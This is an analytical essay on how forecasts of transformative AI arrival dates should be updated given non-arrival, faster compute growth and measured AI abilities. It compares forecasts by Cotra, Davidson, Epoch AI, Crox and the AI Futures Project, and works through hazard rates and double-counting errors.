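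Growth did not run out, and the choice between 5% and 10% now matters. By the end of 2026, a forecaster who had started with Cotra's original figures would have to remove the 10% and rescale. The probability of arrival by 2030 would then be 5 ÷ 90, or 5.6%. A forecaster who had used the commenter's amendment would get 10 ÷ 95, or 10.5%. Both started with 15% by 2030 and have seen no arrival, but the first had placed most of that 15% on years that have now passed. Forecasters who give cumulative figures for a few round dates should convert them to hazards before publishing, because a dip in the hazard like this one is hard to see in cumulative figures.

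### Before or after easy scaling runs out

The spending boom came up again in *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023. In it, Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (then at Epoch AI) compared their forecasts of when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people could do fully remotely in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

The moderator, Oliver Habryka, suspected that much of the gap between Kokotajlo and Cotra came from a "compute overhang". In 2023 a company could scale up training a great deal by spending more on chips that were already available. After a few years of this, further growth would require expanding the whole supply chain, which money alone cannot do quickly. A forecaster who thinks the remaining easy scaling falls slightly short of what is needed will therefore give a much later date than one who thinks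 it is enough. Habryka pointed out that a small change in Cotra's compute requirement would move a lot of probability from after the overhang to before it.

Cotra expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, and gave about a 25% chance that AI could do the remote jobs by then. She expected progress to slow after that, because companies would need more data centres, more chip factories and more of the machines that equip those factories. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that the overhang would be enough.

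Cotra's figures imply a clear fall in the yearly probability. If the overhang lasts four years, a 25% probability over that period means an average hazard of 6.9% a year, and reaching 50% nine years later requires an average of only 4.4% a year. If it lasts three years, the hazard falls from 9.1% to 4.0%. The drop is milder than in Cotra's 2022 figures, and it comes much earlier.

In the scenario Erdil considered most typical, developers reach training runs of 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP in five to ten years, after which supply constraints make further scaling increasingly difficult. Algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. Erdil did not expect 10^30 FLOP to be enough for AI to replace people in most tasks, so in this scenario the overhang runs out and AI remains a valuable but ordinary industry. Cotra gave a 15% probability to this scenario or a slower one.

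Erdil's distribution also has a long upper tail. Its median is 40 years, but it gives a one-third chance of more than 75 years and a one-fifth chance of more than 175. The average hazard falls from 1.7% a year over the first 40 years to 1.2% between 40 and 75 years and 0.5% between 75 and 175.

Part of the reason was that Erdil doubted the whole approach, giving only a 50% chance that compute-based models had captured most of what matters. If they had, Erdil said, the forecast would look much like Cotra's. If they had not, Erdil saw no clear route to such AI and defaulted to much longer timescales. A mixture like this produces a falling hazard even if the hazard within each half does not fall. Suppose the compute-based half gives a 60% probability of arrival before scaling slows, and the other half gives 5%. If nothing has arrived by then, the weight on the compute-based half drops from 50%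 to 40 ÷ (40 + 95), or about 30%, and the forecaster then relies mainly on the slow half.

Developers have not yet used up the overhang, since the most expensive documented run still costs hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than the tens of billions that Cotra expected by about now. If training compute grew fivefold a year from 10^27 FLOP, it would reach the lower end of Erdil's range in 2028 and the upper end in 2031. Revenue has grown much faster than in Erdil's scenario, where a single laboratory might earn around $30 billion a year by 2033. 80,000 Hours estimates that frontier models already bring in over $100 billion a year. The years to which the forecasters gave the highest probability are therefore still under way, and the absence of transformative AI so far favours Erdil's slow scenario less strongly than it would if companies had already spent everything they could.

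### Why growth may slow around 2030

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the best-known short version of the argument in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), where he wrote that AGI would come in "either this decade or bust". The training compute of frontier systems had been growing more than fourfold a year. Patel argued that this could not continue beyond 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and the share of world output that could be spent on training. Progress would then have to come mainly from better algorithms, where researchers would already have made the easiest discoveries, and the yearly probability of AGI would fall sharply.

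Patel admitted that "bust" was an exaggeration. Patel was claiming that the yearly probability would be lower, and still gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Patel also called the distribution of arrival dates lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The hazard of a lognormal distribution rises to a peak and then declines, so a lognormal fits Patel's claim.

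80,000 Hours reaches a similar conclusion with newer data. It expects the main drivers of progress to continue until at least 2028, but thinks investment in compute and research cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. It adds that reinforcement learning now uses most of the training compute, so developers can no longer scale it up faster than total training compute.

Training runs also cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Beyond a certain length, a run that starts early will finish no better than a shorter one that starts later, because the later run can use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that this length is about nine months and expects frontier runs to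 reach it around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The effect on the forecast would be moderate. Without the 1.4-fold yearly gain, effective compute would grow 7.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold, and g would fall from 1.03 to 0.88. In the running example, this lowers the probability for the coming year from 9.1% to 7.6%. Epoch AI points out that developers could make up the loss by using more chips at once, so this limit alone would not produce a collapse like the one Patel described.

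Money is the limit most people have in mind, but it is very uncertain when spending will reach that limit. At Grok 4's price, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1 billion. In 2023, Epoch AI put the most anyone would spend on a run at between $16 billion and $1.7 trillion. If the cost of the largest run keeps rising 2.4-fold a year, it will reach the low end of that range in early 2030 and the high end in 2035. A forecaster who takes the range seriously should lower g gradually over the first half of the 2030s.

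Revenue makes the later dates more plausible than they were in 2022, when Cotra imagined a boom that would be hard to sustain without transformative AI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that computing capacity costs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from customers. A company with such margins can pay for larger training runs from its profits. But higher revenue does not speed up the construction of chip factories or power stations, so physical supply may become the tighter limit.

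### If AI speeds up its own development

All of these arguments assume that human researchers produce algorithmic progress at a steady or declining pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario published by their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected progress to slow as growth in training compute and in the number of researchers slowed, but that expectation did not yet account for any research that AI does itself.

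That qualification became the main issue within months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel gave up most of the previous year's forecast. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In 2025 Patel had assumed that relying on algorithms would mean slow progress, but if AI can do the research, it might make many years' worth of discoveries in a single year.

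Patel's main evidence was AI's success with well-defined problems in mathematics. AI research seems even better suited to AI than mathematics is, because a laboratory mostly wants to know whether a new method trains better models and has less need to explain why. Patel also cited Anthropic's statement that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

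METR's assessment of Anthropic had an even larger effect on the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given a probability under 4% for progress this fast in November 2026. They now all think that an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their probabilities that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

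In the running example, multiplying g by 1.7 raises it to 1.75 orders of magnitude a year, and this change alone raises the probability for 2027 from 9.1% to 17%. For the probability to reach 50%, effective compute would have to grow about ten-thousandfold in the year. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's probabilities must therefore expect much more acceleration during 2027, or believe that the requirement is much closer to the frontier than in the running example. The group appears to believe both. Its estimates come mostly from extrapolating what AI can already do in research and how quickly this is improving, and such evidence can outweigh a distribution formed in 2023.

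Erdil is more doubtful about the acceleration. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo estimated the chance that AI, with a fixed supply of chips, improves its own algorithms enough to make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil put it at 10% to 20% over the next three years and Kokotajlo at over 50%. Those are average yearly probabilities of 3.5% to 7% for Erdil and more than 20% for Kokotajlo. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is now 2040, more than twenty years earlier than the comparable estimate from 2023.

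A forecaster can add this possibility to the running example as a small chance of a very large g. Ten years of progress at the current rate is more than ten orders of magnitude, enough to cover 98% of the remaining distribution. If there is a 5% chance of that much progress in 2027, and growth is otherwise normal, the probability of arrival that year is 0.05 × 98% + 0.95 × 9.1%, or about 14%. With Kokotajlo's 20% instead of 5%, it is about 27%. The disagreement between 5% and 20% changes the 2027 probability more than the choice between a sharp cut and a one-order ramp does.

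The calculation is still too simple, because it treats the growth rate and the requirement as unrelated. AI can speed up research that much only if it is already very good at research, and in that case the requirement for transformative AI is probably close too. If the requirement is 10^38 FLOP, today's systems are presumably missing something important, and a research explosion in 2027 is unlikely. A simulation can represent this link, which the hazard formula cannot, if each run draws a requirement first and then speeds up algorithmic progress as effective compute approaches it. Most runs with explosive growth will then be those with low requirements, so adding the feedback loop makes early arrivals earlier and changes late ones much less. If growth in compute slows around 2030 and no explosion has happened by then, Patel's argument from 2025 applies to the remaining runs.

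## How published distributions changed between 2020 and 2026

Between 2020 and 2026, the median arrival date for transformative AI, or something close to it, moved from about 2050 to around 2030 or earlier in the leading compute-based forecasts. The fact that transformative AI has not yet arrived cannot explain this shift, because it makes the median later. If compute grows exactly as a forecaster expected and nothing else changes, each year without transformative AI rules out the earliest dates in the forecast. For example, Epoch AI's 2023 model gave a 10% probability of arrival by 2025 and 50% by 2029. Ruling out arrival by 2025 moves the median to the date by which the original model gave a 55% probability, which is between 2029 and 2030.

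Two things outweighed this effect. Effective compute grew faster than forecasters had expected, and many of them concluded from other evidence that transformative AI would need less of it.

### Eight forecasts

The table includes John Crox's 2025 rerun of Davidson's model and two forecasts by the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, the first being the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The forecasts cover different events. Cotra and Epoch AI forecast transformative AI, Davidson and Crox forecast AI that could do all cognitive or economic tasks, and the last two rows concern AI that takes over programming or AI research.

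| Forecast | Largest run then, FLOP | Median requirement, FLOP (algorithms of) | Range of dates | Median date | Explicit update on non-arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | about 10^35 (2020) | 10% by 2032, 60% by 2064 | about 2050 | yes, a ramp |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | about 10^24 | 3 × 10^29 (2020) | not published | 2028 to 2030 | no |
| Cotra, 2022 | 10^24 to 10^25 | not published | 10% by 2026, 60% by 2050 | 2040 | no |
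| Davidson, 2023 | about 10^25 | 10^36 (2022) | 10% by 2029, 80% by 2070 | 2043 | no |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | about 10^25 | 10^30 to 10^31 (2023) | 10% by 2025, 90% by 2084 | 2029 | yes, by time at each level |
| Crox, 2025 | about 10^26 | 2 × 10^32 (2022) | 2026 to 2035 across scenarios | about 2030 | no |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | depends on coding ability | 9% by 2026, 94% by 2050 | late 2029 | no |
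| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | about 10^27 | depends on research speed | not comparable | 2027 | no, but on faster research |

Two of the requirements are reconstructions. Cotra's comes from the medians and weights of the separate hypotheses, and Epoch AI's comes from its median date. Effective compute in Epoch AI's model started at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and grew by 0.8 to 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, so it would reach 10^30 to 10^31 FLOP in 2029. In the December 2025 row, the median date is Kokotajlo's for AI that takes over programming, but the range is his for AGI.

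In 2020, Cotra estimated when a developer could afford the compute for transformative AI. Cotra told Filan that this was a concrete stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI, which might come earlier or later than the compute became affordable. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with those of a forecasting tournament, Cotra's model gave a 46% probability that the compute would be attainable by 2050.

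Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast used Cotra's framework with a median compute requirement almost six orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's. Kokotajlo replaced each input in Cotra's spreadsheet with a value that seemed more accurate and got a median date of about 2030. A critic later asked why anyone should trust a method that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who sets the inputs, and suspected that the intuition had come first. Kokotajlo replied that experimenting with the model had changed the intuitions, but accepted that they still played a central role. The critic has a point about the compute requirement, since the failure of training runs of about 10^24 FLOP to produce transformative AI could not show whose median was closer.

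Some published figures changed for reasons unrelated to AI. In August 2023 Epoch AI fixed a bug that had produced extremely low compute requirements in a small percentage of simulations. Until January 2024 it also rescaled its probabilities for arrival dates to sum to one by 2100, so its charts showed transformative AI as certain to arrive by then. Anyone comparing two versions of a forecast should check for changes like these before attributing a difference to new evidence.

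### Why Cotra's forecast moved in 2022

The most important reason for Cotra's 2022 revision was a lower bar for what counts as transformative AI. In 2020 Cotra had pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 Cotra thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine learning researchers and engineers. If people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. The world would therefore reach the original bar soon after the lower one, so Cotra could treat the two as nearly the same event.

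One commenter doubted the tenfold speed-up because research at the largest scale needs scarce computing power as well as labour, and replacing the researchers would not make the experiments run faster. This is a serious objection, and later modellers took account of it.

The lower bar also made training on short tasks look sufficient. In 2020 Cotra had expected a transformative model to need the ability to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Developers might have to teach this by meta-learning, in which the model learns a whole new skill in each training example. Each example could take the model hours or longer, and the compute requirement grows in proportion. By 2022 Cotra had seen little sign that meta-learning was starting to need less compute, but now doubted that the first transformative models would need meta-learning. Programming offers vast amounts of public training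 data, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code, so a model trained on short tasks might speed up AI research without learning new skills efficiently.

Cotra therefore added a hypothesis based on enlarging language models to roughly the size of the brain. Its effective horizon is about one subjective second, compared with typically 32 seconds for the short-horizon hypothesis of 2020. The shorter horizon alone lowers the compute requirement by a factor of 32, or 1.5 orders of magnitude.

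Other reasons concerned how soon developers could afford the compute. A dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as Cotra had estimated. The 2020 model had also left out the investment that useful AI would attract and the help AI could give its developers.

Progress since 2020 mattered less. Cotra had already given an 80% probability that scaling up the methods of 2020 would eventually work, so two more years of successful scaling raised that probability only modestly. Scores on several benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted, but Cotra was unsure how much weight to give this, since estimates based on the brain's computation don't clearly imply particular benchmark scores. A commenter noted that two of the four benchmarks, a mathematics test and a test of general knowledge, accounted for most of the surprise, and that the record scores came from fairly simple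 methods run with a lot of compute.

Cotra expressed the overall change as a likelihood ratio. The probability of arrival by 2036 had risen from 15% to 35%, so the odds had risen by a factor of

(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) = 3.05

In other words, what Cotra had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. This ratio includes the fact that transformative AI had not yet arrived, which on its own lowers the probability. If the 2020 forecast had given a 1% probability of arrival by 2022, ruling out arrival by then would have lowered the 15% to 14 ÷ 99, or 14.1%. The rest of the evidence would then need a ratio of about 3.3 to raise the probability to 35%.

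Cotra thought the right size of the update was hard to judge. A large change would make the 2020 report look worse, which gave Cotra an incentive to change too little. But most of Cotra's friends already expected transformative AI soon, and Cotra had heard far more criticism for predicting it too late than for predicting it too early.

### How Davidson's model treats low requirements

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) kept the requirement high, with a median of 10^36 FLOP using 2020 algorithms. The model's website uses 2022 algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the two versions differ by about one order of magnitude. The model reaches earlier dates than Cotra's because AI speeds up research before it can do everything. Its central assumption is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI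 able to do 20% of them.

Davidson relied on evidence of how little AI could do. In 2023, AI's economic impact was less than $100 billion a year, which suggested that it could not readily automate even 1% of cognitive tasks. Davidson describes no separate step for ruling out levels of compute that developers had already tried. Such a step would have removed very little of the distribution, because only about 1% of the model's simulations reach AGI before early 2025.

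The absence of partial automation is stronger evidence than the absence of full automation, which, under a strict threshold, counts only against compute requirements below the frontier. Davidson's central estimates put two orders of magnitude of effective compute between automating 1% of tasks and 20%, and four more between 20% and 100%. If AI is still below 1%, full automation should need over a million times the effective compute of current models, so the absence of partial automation also counts against requirements far above the frontier. But this conclusion is only as reliable as the estimated gap, which Davidson considered very uncertain.

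The same reasoning lowers the estimated requirement once AI begins to automate some tasks. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, and chose 2.5% as the central figure. These models used roughly 10^27 FLOP in 2022 terms. Going from 2.5% to 100% on Davidson's curve takes a little over five orders of magnitude more compute, which gives a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36.

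Crox also replaced the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's newer figures, raising the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Original central scenario | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |
| Both, with growth slowing from 2025 | about 2030 |

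The lower requirement moved the date by about eight years and the faster growth moved it by about five and a half, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the 2030 result to the growth figures alone. That makes the result look better supported than it is, because the growth figures come from data on many models, while the 2.5% is a judgement about how much research AI could do.

Crox's aggressive scenario, in which AI could automate all tasks by the end of 2026, has almost certainly failed. In the central scenario, AI could automate 20% of research tasks by then. Anthropic has stated that Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August. That is a different measure, but it gives no sign that the central scenario was too fast.

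### Expected and actual growth

Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with an expected 3.6-fold. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the gap to algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but they did not account for training runs getting longer.

The retrospective also gives 3.6 for the *actual* growth of physical compute, and Crox's figure for Davidson's original model is only 2.5, so the expected rate may have been lower than 3.6. That would make the error larger.

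Even at 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would have grown by 3.6 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and December 2026. With algorithms improving threefold a year, it grew by about 6.4 orders of magnitude, from 3 × 10^23 to 7 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. The frontier is therefore almost three orders of magnitude beyond where the slower rate would have put it, and if the higher rate continues, developers will also get through the remaining orders of magnitude faster.

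### Requirements based on what AI can do

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model starts from METR's time horizon rather than from biology. The time horizon is the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The forecaster chooses the horizon needed for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Extrapolating the trend in time horizons to that point gives the effective compute required.

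With Lifland's inputs, the new model's median for a similar milestone was five years later than that of the model behind *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of the five years to a smaller speed-up from AI before it can do all the programming. Part of this came from correcting the old model's mistaken assumption that software improvements do not get harder to find. Revised inputs, slower growth in compute and staff, and the compute needed for experiments added roughly a year each. The commenter had raised this last limit against Cotra in 2022.

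The dates moved earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The second method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

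Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that takes 21 months, giving a date of spring 2028. The estimates draw partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who probably overstate how much AI helps them. If the doubling time were ten months, the date would be early 2030.

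The November 2026 update conditioned on evidence about the speed of AI progress, not on the fact that transformative AI had not yet arrived. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations from their existing model in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November, to match METR's evidence. In these simulations, the median date for an AI able to replace a company's best researchers was February 2027. The median was later when the simulations also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

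This filtering is truncation based on faster research instead of non-arrival. It discards simulations in which AI is not yet much help, rather than those in which the system already exists. The model had given so large a speed-up a probability below 4%, so the filter discarded nearly all the simulations and moved the forecast a long way. But an observation with such a low probability under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues therefore looked for faults in the model, without reaching firm conclusions. They also used simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

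### Cotra's 2020 distribution at the 2026 frontier

A rough update of Cotra's 2020 distribution needs only the published medians and weights. The approximation below replaces each hypothesis's full curve, which is in Cotra's notebook, with a bell curve centred on the rounded median from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. The standard deviation is four orders of magnitude for the lifetime, genome and evolution hypotheses, and five for the three horizon hypotheses, because the size of the network is also uncertain there. With these widths, the 2020 ramp removes 32% of the lifetime curve, 9% of the short-horizon curve and about 3% or less of each of the others, close to the losses Cotra reported.

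The published weights already include the ramp, so the forecaster should count only losses since 2020:

share surviving since 2020 = share of the original curve above the new frontier ÷ share that survived the ramp

In 2020 terms, the frontier is 4 × 10^27 FLOP if algorithms improved at Cotra's slow rate, or about 7 × 10^29 if they improved threefold a year. At the higher figure, 24% of the original lifetime curve lies above the frontier, compared with the 68% that remained after the ramp in 2020, so the lifetime hypothesis keeps 35% of its 2020 probability.

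| Hypothesis | Weight in 2020 | Lost at 4 × 10^27 | New weight | Lost at 7 × 10^29 | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 36% | 3% | 65% | 2% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 11% | 19% | 27% | 17% |
| Genome | 10% | 6% | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 5% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 2% | 16% | 7% | 17% |
| Evolution | 10% | 0% | 11% | under 1% | 12% |
| None of these | 10% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 12% |

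The lifetime hypothesis loses the largest share of its probability, but it had little to begin with. The short-horizon hypothesis loses more in absolute terms, about five percentage points at the higher frontier. In total, a sharp cut removes 7% of the distribution at the lower frontier and 16% at the higher one. The median requirement rises from 10^35.4 FLOP to 10^36.0 at the lower frontier and 10^36.8 at the higher one.

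The approximation is not very sensitive to the widths. Setting every standard deviation to four lowers the total removed at the higher frontier from 16% to 14%. The medians matter somewhat more. Cotra put the short-horizon median nearer 10^31 than 10^32, which would raise that hypothesis's loss from 27% to 33%.

The forecast dates could move earlier even though the requirement rose, because non-arrival added 1.4 orders of magnitude to the requirement while the frontier advanced by 6.4. The median requirement was about 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3 in 2020, and in 2026 it is 6.9 above the largest run. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will reach the new median in 2033, compared with 2032 if the forecaster had never removed the compute levels that failed to produce transformative AI. Six years of non-arrival therefore delay the median date by a little over a year.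 Slower growth after 2030 would make both dates later.

The higher frontier also contradicts Cotra's original assumption that, under the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, better algorithms could reduce the compute needed by at most about two orders of magnitude by 2100. A threefold gain every year from 2020 to 2026 comes to 2.9 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who accepts that gain should therefore raise the limit as well as the growth rate, or the model will leave no room for further algorithmic progress under these hypotheses.

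Besides non-arrival, the abilities of current AI systems are evidence about the weights. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, and that this rules out the hypothesis based on a horizon of seconds. This argument confuses task length with Cotra's effective horizon, which concerns how soon feedback comes during training. If models that learned mainly from short examples can now complete long tasks, short-horizon training looks more promising than it did in 2020. The evidence is mixed, because developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks.

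Suppose a forecaster judges that the abilities of current models are five times as likely under the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses as under the others. Applying this factor of five to the weights at the higher frontier raises the short-horizon hypothesis from 17% to 49% and lowers the median requirement from 10^36.8 to 10^35.2 FLOP. This fairly modest judgement would cancel the whole effect of six years of non-arrival on the median.

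## Checking an update for errors

A forecaster who adjusts for the abilities of current models, as well as for the absence of transformative AI, can easily count the same fact twice. A finished update is worth checking for this, and for mismatched base years, an overlong ramp and unexplained dips in the yearly probability. Other easy mistakes are reading an old forecast as if it were new, treating all failed training runs alike, and assuming that they failed only for lack of compute.

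### Counting the same failure twice

Suppose that, before the latest training runs, a forecaster would have given 20% to requirements in the first order of magnitude above today's frontier and 80% to higher ones. A ramp that halves the 20% leaves 10 ÷ 90, or 11%. A second forecaster draws a distribution from scratch in December 2026, after using current models and seeing what they get wrong, and gives 11% to the same range. Applying the ramp then lowers this to 5.6 ÷ 94.4, or 5.9%. Both forecasters know the same facts, but the second has counted the failure of current models twice.

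To check whether a distribution already reflects the failures, the forecaster can use Davidson's thought experiment about someone in isolation since 1956, but with a later date. The forecaster imagines going into isolation at the end of 2022 and hearing only how much compute the largest runs have used since. If they would write down the same distribution they have now, it does not yet reflect the failures, and they still need to update it. If they would put clearly more probability on low compute requirements than they do now, they have already made the update by judgement.

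It is hard to remember what one would have thought before using a model, so a dated, written forecast is better evidence than memory. One can also build the starting distribution from facts unrelated to recent models. Davidson did this by using the record of other ambitious technologies to choose the probability of success on the first trial.

Applying a sharp cut twice at the same frontier does no harm, because the second cut has nothing left to remove. Applying a ramp or a Poisson update twice squares the share of probability that each requirement keeps, so one half becomes one quarter. In the running example, applying the one-order ramp a second time lowers the probability of the next order of magnitude from 4.9% to 3.4%. This double update produces a dip just above the frontier that is deeper than the forecaster can justify. Dividing the final density by the likelihood and rescaling recovers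 the distribution the forecaster must have held before the runs. In the two-forecaster case, undoing the ramp on 5.9% gives 11%, so a forecaster who would really have said 20% before the runs has applied the ramp twice.

A forecaster can also count evidence for early arrival twice. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of new models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon needed to automate programming from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. Cutting the target to a third removes about 1.6 doublings (log2(3)), or around six months at the new rate. This second change counts the same evidence again if Opus 4.6 was impressive only because it could complete long tasks, but uses new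 information if the model was impressive in ways that the measurement misses. Kokotajlo could check by asking what target would have seemed right to someone who knew only the model's measured horizon.

### Reading an old forecast as if it were new

A commenter who compared Cotra's forecasts reports that the original 2020 model gave 5.23% by 2028 and 9.13% by 2031. Someone who reaches 2028 without transformative AI and wants the chance of arrival by 2031 should calculate

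(9.13 − 5.23) ÷ (100 − 5.23) = 4.1%

Using 9.13% would more than double the answer. Subtracting without rescaling gives 3.9%, which is nearly right only because the forecast put so little probability on dates that have already passed. Rescaling matters more for forecasts that put more probability on early dates. Cotra later gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by about 2031, though for a weaker milestone. If the milestone has not been reached by 2028, the chance of reaching it by about 2031 is 25 ÷ 75, or 33%. The commenter describes the change from the 2020 model as roughly fivefold, but for this period it is eightfold.

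If a cumulative probability curve is above zero at today's date, nobody has updated it. In December 2026, only part of the 5.23% is for dates that have passed, so the 2020 model's chance of arrival by 2031 is between 4.1% and 9.1%.

Even this may remove too much, because Cotra's dates mark when a developer could *afford* the compute. If training and releasing the model then took two years, the absence of transformative AI in 2028 would rule out only the cases in which the compute was affordable by 2026.

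Conditioning on the date also assumes that compute grew as the old forecast expected. The forecaster can test this by comparing the probability the forecast put on dates that have passed with the probability it put on compute requirements below the current frontier. Cotra's 2020 model put less than 5.23% on dates that have passed, while a sharp cut at the frontier removes 7% to 16% of the rough reconstruction of its requirements. This gap means developers have moved through the distribution faster than the forecast expected. Rescaling the old dates cannot correct for that, so the forecaster should update the requirement and work out new dates from it.

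Some old forecasts already rule out AGI in years that were still in the future when the forecasts were made. In 2021, Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, but he noted that a reader who judged AGI impossible before the end of 2028, because the systems of the time were so far from it, would get roughly half that, or 4%. Someone who starts from the 4% in December 2026 should not lower it again for the years since 2021, because the 4% already gives those years no probability.

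### Near misses and far misses

A model that falls just short of being transformative and one that falls far short both count as failures, but they suggest very different remaining distances. Davidson's 2021 framework ignores this on purpose, since it uses only the fact that AGI does not exist. To include it, the forecaster can split the likelihood in two:

P(no arrival and these abilities | requirement) = P(no arrival | requirement) × P(these abilities | no arrival, requirement)

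The first factor is the likelihood used in a cut, ramp or Poisson update. The second is the chance that models which failed would be as capable as current ones. Separating the two factors guards against double counting, because the second already assumes the failure.

In the running example, a sharp cut leaves an 8.8% probability that the requirement lies within the next order of magnitude of compute and a 21% probability that it lies within the next two. Suppose current AI abilities are three times as likely if the requirement lies within those two orders as if it lies further away. The probability for the next order then rises to 19%. If current abilities were instead a third as likely, it would fall to 3.4%. A forecaster who updates only on the absence of transformative AI would give 8.8% in both cases.

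The factor of three is a judgement, and few forecasters have published their own. The 2023 dialogue between Cotra and colleagues is an exception. Kokotajlo sketched a scenario that ends in AGI in late 2026, and all three participants gave the probability they would assign to AGI by 2027 after each stage.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
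| Early 2024: a larger model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a still larger model that plays some games at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: an AI coworker that doubles researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all of its developer's research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

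AGI does not exist at any of these stages, so non-arrival alone could not have raised the probabilities. Converting them to odds shows how much weight each person gave to the abilities. From the start to late 2025, Kokotajlo's odds rise by a factor of 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by 6.7. The three mostly agreed on how strong the evidence was but started from different probabilities.

The participants admitted that the stages are vague. Erdil jumped to 95% on the assumption that AI was doing nearly all the work of running a laboratory, and would have updated far less if it were doing only the research. The late-2025 stage roughly matches the twofold speed-up in programming that Kokotajlo estimated for August 2026, so reality appears to be about a year behind the scenario. The scenario's probabilities were for a fixed date, so readers can't use the 2025 row today without adjusting it.

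### Updating on measured abilities

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made two updates in opposite directions within about seven months. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. By August, Greenblatt had lowered these to about 15% and 45% (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025).

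Eight months without full automation can explain very little of that change, since Greenblatt had hardly expected full automation so soon. The change came from how AI performed on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had thought that by then AI might succeed half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours, but it did not. Several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 historically, but Greenblatt expected them to double about every 170 days from then on. At that pace, AI would need four more years to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time.

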